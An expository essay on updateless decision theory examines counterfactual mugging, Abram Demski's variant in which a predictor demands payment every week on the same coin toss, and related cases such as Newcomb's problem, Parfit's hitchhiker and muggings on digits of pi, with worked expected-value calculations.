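# Updateless decision theory when a predictor keeps demanding payment on the same outcome

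## Predictors, policies and the single counterfactual mugging

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. On the standard account, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This account leaves room for dispute when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong in 2009, is one attempt to settle such cases. An agent that follows UDT will sometimes hand over money even though it knows that nothing will come of the payment. Paying once is odd, and paying every week when the same party returns with the same story is harder to accept, but any defence of paying every week has to start from the defence of paying once.

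### Newcomb's problem

The single counterfactual mugging descends from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent ranks its options by what they cause. It takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent ranks its options by what it should expect on learning that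 it had made each choice. It takes only the opaque box, because it should then expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if it takes both.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff even when the predictor is often wrong. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives expected payoffs of $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking two when the predictor is right only 75% of the time. With these prizes, the advantage of taking one box disappears only when accuracy falls to about 50.05%.

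In a variant closer to UDT, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second if and only if it foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. Here EDT gives the same recommendation as CDT. Once the agent sees the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain, so it takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of such an agent at about $11,000, and those of an agent that had committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 at $990,010. CDT and EDT agents both lose the money because they reason from what they have seen, so the difference between causal and evidential reasoning cannot explain this gap.

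### Nesov's coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaced the boxes with a coin. A predictor, which he and most later writers call Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it foresees that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this at the moment when the predictor appears, reports tails and asks for the money. Tails is thus the paying branch and heads the receiving branch. (Some authors swap the sides.)

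Nesov ruled out most ways of avoiding the dilemma. The predictor is honest and the agent knows it. Paying changes nothing else. The agent had no warning, so it could not commit itself in advance, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay. A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so that a reader who believes in many physical worlds cannot suppose that a copy of the agent is collecting $10,000 in a large share of them. The postscript also makes the deal unique, so the agent will never meet the predictor again. Dropping that last stipulation produces the repeated demand.

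Although counterfactual mugging resembles Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box usually gets the million, while an agent that pays the mugger is certain to lose $100. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging calls a case "all-upside" if updateless choice improves the agent's present situation, and "mixed-upside" if the benefit goes to other selves the agent might have been. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, so success in Newcomb's problem does not show that one should pay the mugger.

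### Prior, policy and the updateless rule

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. After an observation, the agent can condition on it by ruling out the possibilities that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. An updateful agent chooses using the resulting probabilities. A policy specifies what the agent does after each observation it might make, such as "pay on tails, accept the money on heads". Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, whatever it has since observed.

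MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two changes in this definition. The agent evaluates a decision rule instead of a single act, and it stops conditioning on its observations. The first change makes little difference on its own, because an agent that sees tails, rules out heads, and only then compares policies will find that "pay on tails" costs $100 and earns nothing.

Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post of 13 August 2009 that, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, did not yet use the name. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The algorithm works out what would follow from each possible output on that input, counting every place where something runs the algorithm or computes the same result by other means, such as in a good predictor.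 It never sets the probability of an excluded world to zero.

In the 2009 version the agent still picked its output one input at a time, and this turned out to be a defect. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with an agent that sees a coin and must choose between $10 and $20, while the experimenter simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that settles each answer separately may expect its counterpart to take $10 and so take $10 itself. Dai's repair, of February 2010, was to choose the whole policy at once, and the agent then always gets $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the repaired rule compactly. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

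EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

Despite its name, an updateless agent uses what it observes in the last step, since f*(X) depends on X. One of Dai's own examples is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy under the prior is to announce the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises probabilities after every draw, announces the same numbers. They agree because what the agent announces after two red balls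 affects its score only in runs where two red balls have come out, so it loses nothing by considering only those runs. Updateful and updateless choices can differ only when the agent's response in one branch affects its payoff in another, as in counterfactual mugging, where its response to tails determines what it receives on heads.

### The arithmetic of paying once

Two policies matter, and the sums are short.

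| Policy | Tails | Heads | Value by the prior | Value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both agents calculate correctly but use different probabilities. The updateless agent uses the prior, under which paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so it pays. The updateful agent puts probability 1 on tails, finds that paying costs $100, and refuses.

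The argument does not require a fair coin. If q is the prior probability of tails, paying has positive expected value when (1 − q) × $10,000 exceeds q × $100, which holds when q is below 100/101 (about 99.01%). A UDT agent with a 99% prior on tails would still pay, for an expected gain of $1, but one whose prior made tails certain would refuse. Whether a UDT agent pays therefore depends on which state of knowledge counts as its prior, and the theory's definition does not specify this.

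Paying can also be the better answer when the predictor is inaccurate. Dai modelled the problem as a small program that uses the agent's one answer twice, once when the predictor asks for the money and once, through its prediction, when it decides on the reward. With Nesov's sums, paying is better if it makes a prediction of payment more than one percentage point likelier, because one extra percentage point of chance of $10,000 on heads offsets the loss of $100 on tails. All these figures treat money as utility, as Dai did for simplicity. Most people value the ten-thousandth dollar less than the first, but the reward is a hundred times the payment, which leaves a wide margin for that.

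### Whether to pay

LessWrong's entry reports general agreement that an agent able to commit to paying before the toss should do so, and says the dispute is entirely about the case where it did not. Those who would pay hold that the missing opportunity makes no difference. They argue that if the agent can work out now what it would have committed to, it can do that, and a predictor that foresees this will treat it the same as an agent that had committed. One commenter on Nesov's post reversed the scene, so that the predictor announces that the coin landed heads and that it would have paid $10,000 had the agent been the sort to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were that sort, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

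Others have argued from the purpose of decision theory. People work out how to choose before they face most of their choices, and someone comparing methods in advance can see that the one that pays does better on average. If asked early enough, an updateful agent would want to restrict its own later choices, which seems a fair objection to its way of choosing.

An agent that refuses to pay can grant nearly all of this. It would have missed $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but the coin landed tails. Repeating what would have happened on heads gives it no reason to care about that outcome, and the appeal to the average looks circular, because the average includes the branch whose relevance is in question. The comparison with Newcomb's problem doesn't help either, because an agent there gets the million by acting as if it had committed itself, whereas an agent here keeps its $100 by acting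 as if it had made no commitment. LessWrong's entry notes that Nesov himself saw this difficulty: the forum's motto that rationalists should win can be read as advice to keep the money.

The charge of circularity also applies to the case for refusing, though, because scoring the options by the tails branch alone assumes updateful choice from the outset. The heads branch is also part of the problem as stated. Without it, a stranger would be asking the agent for $100 for no reason, and nobody thinks the agent should pay him. This reply seems enough to show that refusing is not a neutral default. It does not show that paying is correct, since a person can understand why the stranger is asking and still care only about the world that exists.

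Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a symmetric case that was meant to break the tie. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it foresees that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that ignores the branch it is not in refuses and ends with nothing. An updateless agent pays and ends with $9,900 either way. The case is effective against the view that responses on unreal branches can never matter to a sensible agent. It gives weaker support for paying Nesov's mugger, because the payer here gains in the world it actually inhabits, while Nesov's payer loses money there.

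Some updateful agents have a separate reason to pay. Suppose that on heads the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent faithfully enough that the simulated agent also hears the demand. An agent that hears the demand then cannot tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight and cares about the real agent's money in either case, paying is again worth $4,950, this time through ordinary cause and effect. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents who reason like this can reach the updateless answer. The argument fails if the predictor relies on the agent's character or source code without simulating anyone, or if the simulated agent does not care what the real one receives.

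One commenter on Nesov's post had the predictor ask for fifteen murders instead of the $100. Another replied that an agent facing such a demand should sooner conclude that it had gone insane than that the offer was genuine. This suggests that some of the reluctance to pay comes from doubting the story. But doubt cannot explain all of it, because someone persuaded by the argument to pay $100 might still refuse to give up a hand, however honest the predictor was.

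Another worry is that there could be a second predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's. If the agent's prior gives this predictor probability p and the original 1 − p, a policy of paying has the higher expected payoff only while p is below about 0.33. Defenders reply that the agent has met the first predictor and has no evidence of the second, but an updateless agent cannot use that meeting to revise p, so its prior must already have made the second predictor unlikely.

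Sceptics in academic philosophy tend to reject the standard of success. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, grants that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem most of those who take one box leave with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. It still holds that taking both is rational, because anyone who does so is sure to get $1,000 more than by taking one. The same reasoning supports keeping the $100. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* seeks a compromise that keeps the recommendations but grounds them in something like cooperation with one's past self instead of in a theory of rational choice. That may make paying easier to accept, but Nesov's agent had no past self who knew of the offer, so there is no earlier promise for it to honour.

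## The same coin, a new demand every week

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov stipulated that the agent would never see the predictor again. Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, dropped this stipulation in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a post of 12 August 2024. The first visit follows Nesov's story, in which the coin lands tails and the agent pays $100. A week later the predictor asks for another $100 and explains that it is relying on the same toss. The agent pays again. In the third week the predictor asks again, citing the same toss, and the agent asks how long this will go on. The predictor answers that it will go on forever.

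The agent also asks whether the predictor would have kept coming if the coin had landed heads. It would have, and each week it would have simulated what the agent does on tails and paid the real agent $10,000 if the simulated agent gave up $100 that week. Each demand on tails therefore has its own reward on heads. Demski adds that the agent can afford $100 a week, and that losing it hurts less than gaining $10,000 a week would have helped.

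Demski expects many readers who would pay once to start doubting as the weeks pass. In the first few weeks, heads may still feel like a real possibility. By the hundredth, the agent has given up $10,000 for an outcome that never happened, and it may well feel foolish.

Repetition can also make paying look more attractive. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people say yes if the predictor is a regular part of the environment and often asks such questions. They presumably expect to win some of the tosses. Demski's agent can't expect that, because every demand and every reward depends on the same toss.

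### Why updateless decision theory never stops paying

A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, and a policy already covers the second visit and the hundredth, however surprising they are when they come. Number the weeks from 0, and let aₜ be 1 if the policy pays in week t and 0 if it refuses. Let d be the weekly discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives a week from now. By the prior, the policy is worth

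V = Σ dᵗ · aₜ · (½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100) = $4,950 × Σ dᵗ · aₜ.

Each week in which the agent pays adds a positive amount to the policy's expected value, so the best policy is to pay every week. The two probabilities of 1/2 in the formula come from the prior, and no later observation changes them, including repeated reports of tails.

An updateful agent refuses from the first week, for the same reason it refuses a single demand. Neither agent has a reason to pay for a while and then stop. Demski treats the choice between paying forever and refusing forever as equivalent to the choice between paying and refusing a single demand. Demski places policies that pay only in some weeks between these two extremes. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the values are as follows.

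| Policy | Value by the prior | Value on tails | Value on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay in the first week only | $4,950 | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay every second week | $248,744 | −$5,025 | $502,513 |
| Pay for 100 weeks, then refuse | $313,814 | −$6,340 | $633,968 |
| Always pay | $495,000 | −$10,000 | $1,000,000 |

An agent that stops paying after a hundred weeks gives up $181,186 of prior value, measured from the first week. Measured from week 101, the remaining demands are worth $495,000 by the prior, as much as the full series was at the start, so the argument for the next payment is as strong as it was for the first.

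This result depends on using one prior for all the weeks. When a problem opens with the predictor reporting tails, someone has to reconstruct the prior from the description, and the usual reconstruction gives heads and tails equal probability. In a footnote, Demski calls this step extremely important. It matters more when the demand recurs, because the agent already knows the result by the second week, and someone writing down its probabilities at that point could reasonably make tails certain. UDT with that prior refuses to pay. Suppose two UDT agents receive the second demand together, but one began to exist before the toss and the other a few days after it, with the result among its initial beliefs. The older agent pays forever and the younger one never pays, although both now know the same facts and follow UDT correctly.

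The simulation in Demski's story also gives some updateful agents a reason to pay every week. As with a single demand, an agent that thinks it may be the simulated one can have ordinary causal grounds for paying. It learns no more about whether it is simulated from the hundredth report of tails than from the first, so it still has those grounds at every visit. The example therefore distinguishes updateful from updateless agents only if the agent can be sure that it is the real one.

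### Discounting and endless sums

Demski assumes that every dollar is equally valuable and discounts later weeks so that the totals are well defined. If the weekly discount factor d is below 1, the weights 1, d, d², ... add up to 1/(1 − d). At d = 0.99 they add up to 100, so always paying is worth 100 × $4,950 = $495,000 by the prior and costs 100 × $100 = $10,000 in the paying branch. This is a steep discount, since a dollar a year from now counts for about 59 cents. At d = 0.999, where it counts for about 95 cents, always paying is worth $4.95 million by the prior and costs $100,000 in the paying branch. The choice of d cannot reverse the recommendation, because each week's loss gets the same weight as the matching reward, so a higher d increases both totals in the same proportion.

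Without discounting, the endless series has no defined value. Always paying brings an infinite gain on heads and an infinite loss on tails, and half of an infinite gain minus half of an infinite loss is undefined. Expected utility requires a value for each complete history before averaging over the coin, and neither history has a finite one. Averaging over the coin within each week first would give $4,950 a week and a total that grows without limit, but expected utility does not allow that order.

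Restricting the choice to policies that eventually stop does not help, because no such policy is best. Paying for n weeks and then refusing is worth $4,950 × n, so stopping a week later is always better. An agent that kept postponing the date for this reason would in practice pay forever, which is the one policy whose value it could not calculate. If the agent knows which visit will be the last, the difficulty disappears, just as it does with a discount.

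Assuming that every dollar is equally valuable favours paying, but a milder assumption gives the same answer. Suppose someone earns and spends $1,000 a week, and the value of a week's spending rises with its logarithm. The reward multiplies that week's spending by 11 and the payment cuts it by a tenth, so the gain on heads is about 23 times the loss on tails. By the prior, this person should still pay every week. The case is different when the payments come out of fixed savings, as in a separate example of Demski's where the agent has only $500.

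### Three meanings of "the predictor asks again"

A predictor could return every week and cite the same coin on different terms. In the version from Demski's post, each payment has its own reward. In an all-or-nothing version, there is a single $10,000 reward, which the agent receives on heads only if it would have paid all N demands on tails. In a first-payment version, there is also a single reward, but it depends only on whether the agent would have paid the first demand. The last two versions and the sums for them are original to this discussion.

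The table gives expected values under the prior, assuming that every dollar is equally valuable and there is no discounting. In the third column, the agent pays at least once but stops before the last demand.

| What the agent can receive on heads | Paying all N demands | Paying the first k, then refusing | UDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each payment | $4,950 × N | $4,950 × k | Pay every time |
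| $10,000 once, for paying all N | $5,000 − $50 × N | −$50 × k | Pay all if N is below 100, none if N is above 100 |
| $10,000 once, for the first payment | $5,000 − $50 × N | $5,000 − $50 × k | Pay once, then refuse |

If the terms are all-or-nothing, a series of 50 demands is worth $2,500 to a UDT agent and a series of 99 is worth $50. The agent is indifferent to a series of 100 and refuses a series of 101 from the start. It also refuses a series it knows is endless. Paying only some of the demands is pointless, since the agent loses money on tails and forfeits the reward on heads.

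Discounting lowers or removes the limit of 100 demands, depending on when the reward would arrive. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99 and a reward that comes with the last demand, a UDT agent pays for series of up to 69 demands. If the reward comes with the first demand, the agent pays for a series of any finite length, because the present value of the payments never reaches $10,000.

Demski's agent didn't know at first that there would be a second demand. In the all-or-nothing version, this kind of ignorance can lead an agent to keep paying after its losses exceed the possible reward. Suppose that after each demand there is a fixed chance c of another, whichever way the coin landed. The expected number of demands is then 1/(1 − c). Ignoring discounting again, a UDT agent pays if this number is below 100, which means that c must be below 99%. Since c never changes, the expected number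 of demands still to come is the same after any number of payments, so the agent always has the same reason to continue. With c at 98%, it initially expects 50 demands and values the policy at $2,500. About one series in 420 will nevertheless reach 300 demands. By then the agent has paid $30,000 where the only possible reward was $10,000, and under UDT it still makes the next payment, because the limit of 100 applies to the number of demands it expects and not to the number it has already received.

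In the first-payment version, by contrast, a UDT agent pays the first demand and refuses the second. The first payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, and each later one lowers the total by $50 because it costs $100 on tails and earns nothing on heads. If the agent kept paying, the expected value of its policy would fall to zero by the hundredth payment. An agent can therefore be fully updateless and still refuse a repeated demand on the same coin when paying again would have earned nothing on heads.

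Suppose that at the second demand the agent doesn't know whether it faces Demski's version or the first-payment version. Paying costs $100 on tails under both versions, but earns $10,000 on heads only under Demski's. With a fair coin, paying has the higher expected value under the prior if the probability of Demski's version is above 1%. In the original story, the agent can find out which version it faces by asking what would have happened on heads, because the predictor is honest.

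### One mugging with a recurring bill

A reader of Demski's post commented that the example seemed similar to a mugging in which the predictor appears only once but asks for a recurring payment. This is right for a UDT agent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the whole series is worth the same as a single mugging that asks for $10,000 on tails and pays $1 million on heads, which is Nesov's problem with both amounts multiplied by a hundred. Another reader asked why anyone should study repetition instead of simply raising the stakes, since the agent learns nothing relevant from week to week. Demski admitted in reply that the post connected many ideas in a messy way.

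The point about learning seems correct, and it is a problem for anyone who would pay at first and refuse later. The agent was already certain of tails at the first visit, so if this certainty is a good reason to refuse in the hundredth week, it was just as good a reason in the first. Someone who pays ten times and then stops needs a relevant difference between the tenth week and the eleventh, and the passage of time is not one.

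The comparison with a recurring bill is imperfect because someone who sets up a standing payment decides once, and a bank carries out the decision. Demski's agent must choose again every week, knowing that the coin landed tails and not bound by last week's choice. This makes no difference to a UDT agent, which selects the same policy every time, but it matters for an agent whose resolve might weaken.

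Demski's version resembles a subscription, where each fee buys that month's service, while the all-or-nothing version resembles a purchase by instalments, where the buyer forfeits the goods after one missed payment. Someone who pictures instalments will find the payer foolish by about the hundredth week, when the payments reach $10,000. On those terms, they would be right to refuse a series they knew to be endless. On Demski's terms, however, the rewards the agent would have received on heads have reached $1 million by that week. Some of the unease about the example may come from weighing all of the payments against only one of the rewards.

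### Readers who would keep paying

At least three commenters on the post were content to pay every time. One said that UDT's behaviour in the repeated case seemed fine, and thought that the real problems in the area were more about philosophy than learning. Another said that the post had changed their mind, but in favour of paying every demand based on a single coin toss, though they were inclined never to pay if the predictor used a digit of π instead.

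A third commenter avoided infinite sums by assuming that the agent would live another fifty years. The commenter calculated that the agent would pay $182,500 on tails or receive $18,250,000 on heads, and considered this a good bet. Both totals are wrong. They assume daily demands instead of weekly ones, and even for daily demands they are ten times too small. The correct daily totals are $1,825,000 and $182.5 million. Weekly visits would produce about 2,600 demands in fifty years, so the agent would pay $260,000 on tails or receive $26 million on heads. Under the prior, the policy would be worth $12.87 million before discounting. The commenter's conclusion is still right, because the possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss.

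This commenter's one reservation was that a predictor who fails to mention future payments at the outset gives some reason to doubt its honesty. Demski's agent hears only in the third week that the demands will never end. The predictor in the story is honest by stipulation, so the doubt does not arise there. It would arise for someone who met such a predictor in real life, and a strong enough doubt could justify refusing to pay without any objection to UDT.

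The same commenter also compared counterfactual mugging with ordinary betting. A person who loses a bet, and whom nobody can force to pay, is in much the same position as the agent on tails, because the outcome that would have benefited them did not occur and paying now brings them nothing. Most people think the loser should pay. But a bettor has usually agreed to the terms beforehand, and Demski's agent has not, at least on the first visit. By the fourth visit the agent knows the terms in advance, but the later payments are still not ordinary bets, because it also knows the result of the toss, and nobody would accept a bet on a coin they knew had landed against them.

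In replies to these comments, Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with its point. A different example now seemed more convincing to Demski. In it, the agent's prior includes a world of lizards that reward updateful choices. Demski thought the post might have given this example more prominence. In the follow-up *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski described the earlier essay as mostly motivation, with no concrete proposal.

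Demski prefers a compromise. In an exchange about endlessly repeated muggings, Demski suggested paying a finite number of times, or some fraction of the time, so that the agent gets part of the benefit of updateless choice without sacrificing too much in any one branch. The other participant objected that the conflict remains, because the agent must still either pay or refuse each demand. Under the original calculation, the compromise is also worse than paying every week, since each refusal lowers the policy's expected value under the prior. Defending it requires changing the prior or denying that the value of paying simply adds up from week to week.

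## How repetition works with fresh coins, other predictor problems and digits of π

Suppose the predictor tosses a new coin before every visit and keeps its other terms. By the prior, paying is still worth $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays in this fresh-coin mugging for the same reason as in Demski's same-coin version. But the totals it can end up with are very different.

A payer who sees h heads in N weeks ends with $10,000 × h − $100 × (N − h). It is behind only if fewer than one toss in 101 landed heads. After 100 weeks, a single head leaves it $100 ahead, so it has lost money only if every toss landed tails. The probability of that is 2^−100, or about 1 in 10^30. With one coin for all the weeks, the probability of being behind is ½ from the first week onward.

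Both series have an expected total of $495,000 over 100 weeks, without discounting. With fresh coins, the payer gains between $394,000 and $596,000 about 96% of the time. With one coin, the payer either loses $10,000 or gains $1 million, and the standard deviation is ten times as large.

An agent that cares only about expected money is indifferent between the two series, but a cautious one might not be. Someone with $1,000 and no other income would lose all of it before the first reward with probability 1/1,024 on fresh coins and ½ on a single coin. That person could consistently accept the series with fresh coins and refuse the one with a single coin, but the reason for refusing applies before the toss and doesn't depend on having seen tails.

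### Why fresh coins persuade updateful agents

An updateful agent that hears this week's demand knows that paying this week will earn nothing. If next week's coin is new, the agent still gives heads a probability of ½ for that week, so it expects being a payer next week to be worth $4,950. It would therefore like to become a payer from next week on. If the same toss governs every week, the agent has already ruled out heads for all of them, so each future payment looks like a loss of $100.

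In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) used future tosses to argue for paying. In his version, the agent pays $1,000 if the coin lands one way to earn $1 million if it lands the other. He held that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to say yes, although he admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. His argument covers Demski's agent before the coin lands. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, it can expect any number of further visits but no toss whose result is still open.

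An older version of LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging credits Yudkowsky with a second reason to pay, which is that paying now raises the chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round. The entry suggests that causal decision theory (CDT) would agree, but that depends on how the predictor works. If it judges the agent by past behavior, and paying once makes it more than two percentage points likelier to predict payment in the next round, the expected gain in that round exceeds $100. If it reads the agent's source code instead, paying now does not affect the next prediction, so a CDT agent still refuses.

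An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) needs less, because it can treat paying today as a sign that it will pay later. At a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the weeks after this one are worth $490,050 to a consistent payer. The agent should then pay if doing so raises its probability of being a consistent payer by more than about 0.02 percentage points. If every demand instead depended on a single coin that landed tails, paying today would only be evidence of further losses.

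These ordinary reasons probably explain much of the readiness to pay that Yudkowsky saw when the offers are regular, so that readiness is little reason to pay forever on one toss.

Fresh coins also affect whether an agent can learn that it faces a counterfactual mugging. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that a realistic agent has to learn what kind of problem it is in. People who present Newcomb's problem often add that the predictor has played the game for years, with many witnesses, and has never made a mistake. Demski thinks this detail matters because it explains how the agent acquired its beliefs. In a footnote, Demski says the aim is for an agent facing repeated muggings on independent coins to eventually learn to pay. On this view, an agent's confidence about a single mugging rests on what it has learned from similar cases.

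If the predictor tosses a fresh coin each week, an agent can learn from experience that paying is rewarded. An agent that pays for twenty weeks and then refuses for twenty will collect about ten rewards in the first period and none in the second. An agent whose only coin landed tails never receives a reward, whatever it does, so it gets no direct evidence of what the predictor does after heads. It might still learn this from other people whose coins landed heads.

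### A demand and a reward on both sides

In Leong and Cousin_it's symmetric case, which LessWrong calls the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides of the coin bring a demand and a possible reward. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two players are the agent on heads and the agent on tails.

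| What the agent would do on the other side | It pays on this side | It refuses on this side |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | −$100 | $0 |

Refusing on this side leaves the agent $100 richer whatever it would do on the other side, but paying on both sides is far better for it than refusing on both.

If the predictor returns every week and cites the same toss, someone who always pays has $990,000 after 100 weeks, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

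| 100 weeks of paying | Expected total by the prior | Possible totals | Chance of ending behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, fresh coins | $495,000 | From −$10,000 to $1,000,000 | 2^−100 |
| Counterfactual mugging, one coin | $495,000 | −$10,000 or $1,000,000 | ½ |
| Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, one coin | $990,000 | $990,000 | 0 |

This payer would get the same total with fresh coins, so using one toss for every week is harmless in itself. Demski's payer has reason to complain because one side of the coin brings all the demands and the other brings all the rewards, and reusing the toss keeps the agent on the losing side.

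In the symmetric case, an agent could pay even if it cares only about the side the coin landed on. If it knows that it would reason the same way on heads and on tails, it can treat its answer on this side as settling its answer on the other, and it receives the money for that other answer on this side. This is closer to Newcomb's problem than to counterfactual mugging.

Charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads can weaken this explanation, because the agent then faces two different choices and cannot assume it would answer both alike. Paying on both sides then brings $9,800 on tails and $9,900 on heads, still much better than refusing on both. But most agents that would pay $100 for such a reward would also pay $200, so the change does not fully separate the two explanations.

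### Newcomb's boxes and the driver's second fee

Repeating Newcomb's problem with a new prediction each time produces no losing branch either. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes only the opaque box wins an expected $99 million over 100 rounds, while one that always takes both boxes wins an expected $1.1 million.

A long record of correct predictions need not persuade someone who favours taking both boxes. Leslie (1991) imagined having faced the choice twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, with the predictor right every time. He thought the record could seem a strong reason to take one box, while the reasons for taking both could seem as strong as ever. An agent that takes both can always reply that this round's boxes are already full or empty.

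A reused coin is more like a single prediction that governs every week. Suppose the predictor makes one forecast and, based on it, fills the opaque box either every week or never. An agent that finds $1 million in the first week knows that later boxes will also be full, and it could take both boxes from then on for $1,001,000 a week. UDT recommends this if the forecast was only about the first choice. If the predictor fills the boxes only for an agent that will take one box every week, a UDT agent keeps taking only the opaque box.

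Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same issue with a fee. In Yudkowsky's telling, a driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and offers a ride to town in exchange for $100 from a cash machine there. Both are perfectly selfish, and the driver is very good at reading faces. The traveller knows they will have no motive to pay once in town but promises to anyway, and the driver sees the lie and leaves. A UDT agent follows the policy of paying on arrival, so it can promise truthfully, and the driver takes it to town.

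A week later the driver asks the traveller for another $100 for the same rescue. If foreseeing the first payment was enough to make him stop in the desert, paying the second $100 gains the traveller nothing in any branch, and a UDT agent refuses. If he would have driven on unless he foresaw both payments, the agent pays again, because a policy of refusing the second fee would have left it to die. The same reasoning applies to a weekly fee for life. At a weekly discount factor of 0.99, endless payments of $100 have a present value of $10,000, so a traveller who values its life at more than that would pay them all. As with the contracts for same-coin mugging, the agent's choice depends less on the number of demands than on what each payment was a condition for.

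The hitchhiker's case is all-upside, like Newcomb's problem, because a hitchhiker who has paid for a hundred weeks is alive and knows what the money was for. But the hitchhiker has a practical worry that an agent facing an honest predictor doesn't. A selfish driver would claim that the rescue had depended on a second fee whether or not this was true, and a hitchhiker who believed every such claim would keep paying for a rescue they had already paid for.

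### A digit of π in place of the coin

Some people who would pay on a coin toss become reluctant when the predictor uses mathematics instead. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), the predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even one. Demski's repeated version of this counterlogical mugging uses the same binary digit of π every week. Demski asks readers who would happily pay forever on a coin whether the other value of the digit still feels like a real possibility.

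Unlike a coin toss, a digit of π could not have come out differently. An agent can still be unsure of the digit because it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows, which is called logical uncertainty. An agent that gives the digit a probability of ½ of being even is willing to bet at even odds on either side, much as one would for any remote digit one had not looked up. Nesov also suggested treating the position of the digit as the random element. The 10,000th digit is even (8) and the 10,001st is odd (5), so a predictor that picks a position blindly is in effect tossing a coin.

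Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt because, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains, it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that met this standard would be certain of the digit in its prior, and under UDT it would refuse the first demand. In the LessWrong discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one participant objected that nobody can consistently be certain of the axioms and still give the digit even odds. Another replied that the odds are consistent with what the agent has worked out so far. The reply seems right, but it makes the probability of ½ depend on how much the agent has calculated, so someone has to decide which stage of calculation counts as the prior.

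Repetition makes this decision urgent, because a computer can find the 10,000th digit of π in less than a second. An agent that hears the demand in the first week can easily have checked the digit by the second week. An agent that is updateless about what the predictor tells it but trusts its own arithmetic pays until it has done the calculation, then stops. A fully updateless agent, whose policy covers the case in which it has checked the digit, keeps paying.

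The agent that trusts its arithmetic therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit. While it is still unsure of the digit, it values the remaining demands at $495,000, using a weekly discount factor of 0.99, and it can foresee that calculating the digit would make it refuse them. More time to think can leave it worse off by its own earlier estimate. The coin doesn't raise this problem because the agent learned the result at the first visit.

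The predictor also faces a difficulty. Suppose it uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Because the digit is odd, the predictor must decide whether to pay the reward, which depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. It cannot find this out by running the agent's program unchanged, because a program that calculates the digit will get 5. For example, if the agent's rule is to pay when the digit is odd and refuse when it is even, the predictor would see the program pay and would reward an agent that would have refused the actual demand.

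In Nesov's solution, the predictor replaces the step of the program that works out whether the digit is odd with the false answer "even", then watches what the rest of the program does. The edited program is a different program and contains no contradiction. In this example it refuses, so the agent gets no reward.

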